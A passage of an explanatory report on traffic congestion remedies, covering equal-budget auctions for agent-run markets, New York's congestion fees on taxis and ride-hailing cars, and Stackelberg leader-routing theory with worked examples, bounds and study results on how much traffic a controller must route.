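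Ordinary auctions favour clients with more money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result should pass Dworkin's envy test, meaning no user would prefer someone else's resources and leftover currency to their own. Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and a priority slot is worth 60 credits to one and 40 to the other. If the first user buys it for 50, the slot and the remaining 50 credits are worth 110 to them. The second user keeps 100 credits and would value the first user's bundle at 90, so neither wants to swap.

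Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and a better agent could also get more out of the same resources. People without agents, or who do not want one to trade for them, would have no influence on prices. Requiring a fair division can reduce the total benefit, a loss economists call the price of fairness. Fast automated trading can also fail suddenly, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Tomašev and colleagues want to partly separate the agents' market from the rest of the economy to limit how far such a failure could spread.

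Equal budgets protect users from richer users, but not from an aggregator that bids for many of them. If one operator's agents represent half the users, they hold half the currency, and the operator could coordinate their bids to keep prices low. The proposal also includes no test of whether such a market would reduce congestion.

### New York's charge on hired cars

New York has charged for driving into Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 2025. The toll is $9 a day at peak times for a car with an electronic toll tag. Passengers in hired cars pay a fee on every trip that touches the zone, which is $1.50 with Uber or Lyft and $0.75 in a taxi. Uber and Lyft are the only two companies in the city's high-volume class, according to the *License Pause Report* (2026) from the TLC, the city's taxi regulator.

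| Average per day, 2025 compared with 2024 | Uber and Lyft | Yellow taxis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips to, from or within the zone, January to September | −4.5% | +17.3% | +1.4% |
| Miles driven in the zone and on its excluded highways, January to August | −4.5% | +9.7% | −0.7% |

These figures come from the *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) by the MTA, the transport authority that runs the scheme. The trip total also includes two small groups of hired cars. The MTA found no substantial change in hired-car activity due to the toll. Taxi trips had been growing since March 2024, partly because ride-hailing apps had begun sending customers to taxis. Uber and Lyft trips in the zone had already fallen by 1.8 per cent the year before. Entries by all vehicles fell by 11 per cent.

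The gap between hired and private cars has since widened. On weekdays from March to mid-September 2026, entries by cars, pickups and vans were 7 per cent lower than a year earlier, while entries by taxis and other hired cars were 2 per cent higher, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026). Hired cars now make up more than a third of weekday entries.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) compares New York with other large US cities using Google Maps data, and estimates that the scheme as a whole raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent. Speeds also rose on many roads outside it. The gain in the zone was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, which is consistent with some drivers coming back once the roads were clearer. Returning drivers still have to pay the toll, so the road does not fill up completely,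 whereas the space that a fleet frees does. The estimate does not separate the effect of the hired-car fees from that of the $9 toll.

New York's fees differ from the efficient charge. Uber and Lyft pay the same rate regardless of their shares of traffic. The rate is also the same at midnight as at rush hour, and the same for a three-block trip as for one across the whole zone, so a company cannot reduce its payments by choosing a less crowded route or hour. According to the MTA, the per-trip plan addresses concerns about drivers' job security, which are unrelated to the delay that fleets already take into account.

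Whether hired cars pay too little depends on which fees one counts. Hired cars account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone, according to a presentation by the policy analyst Charles Komanoff in the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026). They supplied only about 27 per cent of the new toll's first-year revenue, or $149.5 million of $550 million, according to Chauffeur Driven's *NYC's Congestion Pricing Is Working*. But their passengers also pay a surcharge introduced in 2019, which brings the total to $3.25 per taxi trip and $4.25 per Uber or Lyft trip. The surcharge raises about $350 million a year, partly from trips north of the zone. Hired cars supply more than half of the combined revenue from the toll and the surcharge.

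Komanoff calls the flat fee arbitrary and inefficient, and proposes instead charging taxis 15 cents and Uber and Lyft 30 cents for each minute in the zone. He estimates, using his own model, that this would raise the same revenue and increase the scheme's speed gain from 4.3 to 6.4 per cent. The city's taxi regulator already receives location data from these vehicles, so a per-minute charge would need little new equipment. The charge would still depend on time in the zone rather than delay to others, but a company would pay more for slow trips and so have a reason to avoid crowded streets.

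Other cities may soon try their own versions. Nessen (2026), in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*, reports that in November 2026, after failing to stop New York's scheme in court, the federal government offered $100 million in grants that large cities can use for congestion pricing and other traffic measures.

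## Routing part of the traffic for the good of the whole network

A city could also route some of the vehicles itself, or have a company do it, and let other drivers choose their own routes. In leader routing, or Stackelberg routing, a leader first assigns part of the traffic to fixed routes, and the remaining drivers then take the quickest routes they can find. The leader plans for their response, whereas the fleets in earlier examples take everyone else's routes as given.

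### Filling the slowest roads first

Suppose one unit of traffic chooses among three parallel roads. Road A takes x when x units use it, road B takes 0.5 + x, and road C always takes 1. Individual users put 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, so every trip takes 0.75 and nobody uses C. A leader can improve on this with a rule called "largest latency first":

1. Calculate the system optimum. Here it puts 0.5 on A, 0.25 on B and 0.25 on C, and total delay is 0.6875.
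2. Rank the roads by their travel times at the optimum, slowest first. C takes 1, B takes 0.75 and A takes 0.5.
3. Send the leader's vehicles down C until it has its optimal traffic, then down B, and so on until the leader has no vehicles left.
4. Let the individual users choose.

Individual users will take road A without any instructions, so the leader saves its vehicles for the roads they avoid.

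| Leader's share of traffic | Leader's vehicles | Time per individual user | Average time per leader's vehicle | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.750 | – | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 on C | 0.700 | 1 | 0.730 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 on C | 0.625 | 1 | 0.719 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 on C, 0.15 on B | 0.600 | 0.869 | 0.708 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 on C, 0.25 on B | 0.500 | 0.875 | 0.688 |

With half the traffic, the leader reaches the optimum, but with a smaller share the rule is not always the best plan. With 0.4 of the traffic, for example, the leader would do better to put 0.25 on B and 0.15 on C, for a total of 0.698. Tim Roughgarden proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard even on parallel roads with linear delays, according to *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010).

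Roughgarden also proved that on parallel roads, a leader who controls a share s of all traffic can use this rule to keep total delay to at most 1/s times the optimum, for any delay functions. With a tenth of the traffic, the leader can keep total delay to at most 10 times the optimum, while without a leader the ratio can be arbitrarily large. For affine delays, the bound is 4/(3 + s). The general bound has a short proof. Let C(y) be the optimal total delay and T the individual users' travel time after they respond to the leader.

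1. If the outcome is not optimal, some road that the leader has not filled carries less traffic than at the optimum. It takes at least T, because otherwise individual users would switch to it. At the optimum it is busier, so it takes at least T then too.
2. The leader fills slower roads before faster ones. All its vehicles are therefore on roads that take at least T at the optimum.
3. Let z be the leader's traffic on roads without individual users, and W the delay this traffic would have at the optimum, which is at least zT. These roads are no busier than at the optimum, and everyone else travels for T, so total delay is at most (1 − z)T + W.
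4. C(y) is at least (s − z)T + W. The ratio of the two is largest when W = zT, and it is then 1/s.

### Networks where the guarantee fails

Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* proves a limit of 1 + 1/s for leader routing on series-parallel networks with a single origin and destination, where s is the leader's share of the traffic. Roughgarden had asked whether a limit that depends only on s holds for all networks. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no such limit exists for any share below 100 per cent.

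Their example has a chain of k short links. With a leader that controls half of all traffic, it works like this:

- A quarter of the traffic is through traffic, which has to cross every link.
- The other three quarters is local, in k equal groups. Each group can cross one link or take a bypass that always takes 1.
- A link takes no time if only through traffic uses it. Its delay rises with local traffic and reaches 1 when the whole local group is there.

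At the optimum, local drivers take the bypasses and total delay is 0.75. Without control, they take the links, which are never slower than a bypass. The leader can keep 0.5 of the 0.75 units of local traffic on the bypasses, but the remaining third uses the links, whose average delay is then 1/3. Through drivers cross all k links, so each trip takes k/3 and through traffic alone has a total delay of k/12. With 90 links this is 7.5, ten times the optimum, and the delay grows with every link added. Controlling the through traffic would not help, since it has only one route.

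The result requires very large networks when the leader's share is high. When the leader controls 99 per cent of the traffic, the same construction needs hundreds of thousands of links to reach ten times the optimum. Bonifaci and colleagues also prove that on any given network, the slowest-first rule keeps the ratio to the optimum below a limit that depends on the network's size and the leader's share.

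Another guarantee holds on every network. A leader that controls a share s of the traffic can keep total delay no higher than it would be if 1 + √(1 − s) times as much traffic were routed optimally. With no leader, the multiple is 2, which is the older result about doubling the traffic. It falls to 1.71 when the leader controls half the traffic and to 1.5 when it controls three quarters.

### When the other traffic belongs to aggregators

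The leader's right plan depends on who controls the rest of the traffic. Harks shows that if a single selfish aggregator controls it and the roads are parallel, the leader can bring about the optimum. The aggregator ignores only the delay it causes the leader's vehicles. The leader therefore uses roads where extra traffic slows nobody, and spreads its remaining vehicles so that the ignored delay is the same on every other road it needs to use.

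Suppose one unit of traffic is split between two roads with travel times x and 0.5 + x, where x is the traffic on that road. Total delay is lowest, at 0.719, with 0.625 on the first road and 0.375 on the second. A leader controls 0.4 of the traffic and an aggregator controls the other 0.6. If the leader puts 0.2 on each road, the aggregator puts 0.425 on the first and 0.175 on the second, because that split equalizes its own marginal cost at 1.05, and the totals are optimal. If the leader instead puts 0.375 on the slower second road and 0.025 on the first, total delay is 0.734. The result is different if the other 0.6 consists of individual users. The leader's even split then does not reduce total delay, while putting 0.375 on the second road produces the optimum.

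Harks analyses a simpler plan for general networks, in which the leader calculates the optimal flow and sends a share s of it down each route. With one selfish aggregator as the follower, total delay is at most (1 + s) times the optimum. This bound rises with the leader's share because an aggregator with all the traffic would reach the optimum on its own. With several aggregators and affine delays, the bound falls from 1.5 without a leader to 1.32 when the leader has half the traffic.

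### How much traffic the optimum requires

In *Traffic Optimization for a Mixture of Self-Interested and Compliant Agents*, Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2018) calculated the smallest share of traffic that a public controller would need to route on six standard test networks. They started from the system optimum and found the routes that were both quickest for a driver and best for society. Self-interested drivers can take those routes without disturbing the optimum. The calculation maximizes the number of these drivers, and the controller has to route everyone else.

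| Network | Roads | Share the controller must route | Reduction in total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 19.8% | 1.8% |
| Chicago, simplified | 2,950 | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 49.6% | 3.4% |
| Chicago region | 39,018 | 53.3% | 5.1% |

The benefit per trip is small. In Anaheim, routing a fifth of the traffic would save an average of 14 seconds, and in the Chicago region, routing more than half would save about 75 seconds.

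Sharon and colleagues suggested that larger networks need a larger share of their traffic routed this way. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Path Controlling of Automated Vehicles for System Optimum on Transportation Networks*, found no such pattern in 11 networks. The share ranged from 14.0 per cent in a large part of central Berlin to 56.6 per cent in Terrassa, Spain. A Berlin district less than a quarter the size of the central Berlin network needed 22.8 per cent, Barcelona 36.0 per cent and Winnipeg 41.8 per cent. The two studies' results are close for the three networks that both covered.

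The share of vehicles that the controller must route can jump when traffic changes slightly. In a Braess network that Chen and colleagues analyse, the optimum at moderate traffic sends everyone along the two outer routes, but the shortcut would be quicker for any one driver, so the controller has to route every vehicle. Once traffic passes a certain level, the roads at either end of the shortcut are so busy that nobody wants to use it, and the required share drops from 100 per cent to zero.

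A controller may need to route a large share of the traffic even when the gain is tiny. If two parallel roads have travel times of x and 0.01 + x, where x is the share of traffic on each road, the user equilibrium is within 0.003 per cent of the optimum, but a controller would need almost half the traffic to reach the optimum. The published shares are also minimums that assume the controller can choose which trips to route, so a city that enrolled the same number of volunteers would probably get some of the wrong trips.

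Below the required share, the benefit may not grow steadily. On the two roads with travel times x and 0.5 + x, a leader with up to 25 per cent of the traffic changes nothing, because individual users offset its moves, but one with 37.5 per cent reaches the optimum. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, find a similar pattern in a model of a highway ramp where entering and exiting vehicles cross paths. As the share of automated vehicles programmed to reduce total delay rises, delay stays constant over ranges of that share and falls only at certain thresholds.

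An authority needs to route far fewer vehicles itself if it can also charge private ones. Chen and colleagues let the authority charge private vehicles according to their exact route. In Barcelona, it would then have to route only 0.175 per cent of vehicles, and the charges would total the equivalent of about 29 minutes of travel time. The authority could also collect nothing, by making some routes so expensive that private drivers never used them. In Anaheim, it would then have to route about 0.7 per cent of vehicles instead of 20.5 per cent. Most of the reduction in that case comes from closing routes to private drivers, which requires the authority to know which route each car takes.

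### Why a selfish aggregator may want to go first

Commitment can also help an aggregator that cares only about its own clients. In the earlier shared-road example, a fleet that chose at the same time as everyone else ended up worse off because individual users replaced the vehicles it diverted. If the fleet instead commits to keeping all its vehicles on the shared road, individual users know that no space will open up, and a tenth of them stay on their own route. The fleet avoids its loss, and the public also benefits because total delay falls from 3.89 to 3.80.

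The commitment has to be believable, because the company would still have an incentive to divert a few vehicles once individual users had settled on their routes. A published routing plan that the company cannot change during the day would be more convincing than a promise.

Fixing routes first can do harm when a company has a rival. In Wan's example of two equal companies, the one that fixes its routes first gains as much as it would by splitting itself in two, but its rival loses and total delay rises by 3 per cent. A regulator that lets a company commit to its routes would therefore need to check whose traffic the commitment displaces.

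### Giving outsiders some weight

A less demanding approach is to have vehicles count part of the delay they cause. As in the experiments with automated vehicles, let β be the weight that each gives to this delay. Chen and Kempe, whose work Bonifaci and colleagues describe, proved that if everyone has the same positive β, total delay is at most 1/β times the optimum on any network. The proof uses a quantity that such drivers jointly minimise:

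P(x) = β C(x) + (1 − β) Σ_a ∫₀^{x_a} c_a(t) dt

The integral never exceeds the delay on the road, so P(x) lies between βC(x) and C(x). If x is the equilibrium and y is the optimum, then βC(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ P(y) ≤ C(y). Raising everyone's β together never increases total delay, for the same reason that merging equal aggregators with identical trips never does.

The guarantee disappears if some drivers are purely selfish. In the chain of links, total delay can then be any multiple of the optimum, however considerate the other drivers are. A mixture can even be worse than if everyone were selfish. In the shared-road example, suppose the first group is selfish and every vehicle in the second group has the same β.

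| β in the second group | Second group's traffic on the shared road | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.80 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 3.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 3.76 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.64 |

When β is 0.5, some of the second group move to the slow route, and selfish drivers fill most of the space they leave. When β is 1, so many move that there are not enough selfish drivers to replace them. Values of β between about 0.47 and 0.56 make traffic worse. The selfish fleet in the same network behaves like vehicles with a β of 0.47 because its share of the shared road is 0.47.

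Yi and Wei found on a different network that full altruism is not always safe either. They describe a more general result by Brown and Marden that any rule that does not depend on the network's layout must increase total delay on some networks if it reduces it on others. For series-parallel networks with both selfish and altruistic drivers, Hill and Brown identified a value of β that balances the possible improvement against the possible harm. A designer can rule out harm in some cases, for example if no route ends up with more selfish drivers than before.

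A moderate weight gives an aggregator a good tradeoff on Pigou's two roads. Suppose a fleet controls half the traffic and individual users make up the rest.

| Weight on outsiders' delay | Fleet's average time | Outsiders' time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.906 | 0.625 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

A weight of one half removes three quarters of the remaining avoidable delay and delays the fleet's clients a quarter as much as full weight would.

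### Who bears the longer trips

Vehicles that a controller routes for the public good often have longer travel times than other vehicles. On the three parallel roads, a leader with half the traffic reaches the optimum, but the average travel time of its vehicles rises from 0.75 to 0.875, while that of the other drivers falls to 0.5. Battifarano and Qian doubt that private companies would accept such a role, since these companies have no inherent reason to put other people's travel time first.

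Measured in units of travel time, a payment of 0.125 per vehicle would leave the leader's clients no worse off than before. The payments would total 0.0625, equal to the routing's total saving. But each client would still prefer to leave, because an unrouted trip takes only 0.5. If the payments came from public funds, keeping clients from leaving would take 0.375 each, which together is three times the total saving.

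Charging the other drivers solves this problem. If they each pay 0.1875 and the leader's clients each receive the same amount, everyone's trip costs the equivalent of 0.6875, less than the original 0.75, and nobody gains by changing groups. The authority would only have to know which vehicles had enrolled. However, drivers who refused to take part would be paying for the scheme, which may make it as unpopular as an ordinary toll.

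Sharon and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, because compulsory road pricing tends to provoke public opposition. Drivers would receive a payment for signing up and then pay tolls that depend on their route. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes instead that automated vehicles that follow instructions take turns making the slow trips. If all the traffic on the three roads took part, everyone would average 0.6875. If only half did, that half would share its slow trips fairly but still average 0.875.

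An authority could instead make public routing a condition of a robotaxi licence. The company would then have to absorb the cost or pass it on to passengers, some of whom might switch to private cars or exempt services. If the controlled share on the three roads fell from half to a quarter, half the saving would disappear.

Human drivers can also ignore their instructions. *A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) identifies this as a major obstacle and points to growing research on ways to encourage compliance without money.

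Controlling fewer vehicles reduces all these drawbacks. In *Mitigating the impact of selfish routing*, Zhang and Nie weigh the reduction in delay against the amount of traffic under control, so their planner may stop well short of the optimum. On the three roads, controlling the first quarter of the traffic produces half of the possible saving.

### What each remedy requires a controller to know

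The remedies differ in how much information they need.

| Remedy | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|
| Leader routing that reaches the optimum | Everyone's trips, how delay on each road responds to traffic, which trips it can control, and whether the others are individual users or aggregators |
| A separate charge for each aggregator | What each company minimises, its optimal flow on each road, and how fast delay rises there |
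| One set of tolls, found by trial | The target traffic pattern and the flows that follow each change in tolls |
| Vehicles that count part of the delay they cause | How much one more vehicle slows the traffic on each possible route |

Leader routing requires the most knowledge because the controller has to predict how other drivers will respond. Considerate vehicles can operate with the least, but a designer who wants to be sure they will not increase delay needs much the same knowledge as a leader.

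Computing time is another constraint. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (2026) notes that assigning routes to all vehicles jointly becomes harder as networks and traffic grow, while a working system needs good answers quickly. It is easier to check whether a particular group of vehicles is large enough to produce the optimum. Because the optimal traffic on each road is already known, Sharon and colleagues can do this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. If the group is too small, the controller again faces the NP-hard problem of finding the best plan for that group.

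A controller can get part of the benefit with much cruder information. Google's field test used a list of regularly congested road segments and didn't calculate an optimum or how anyone would respond.
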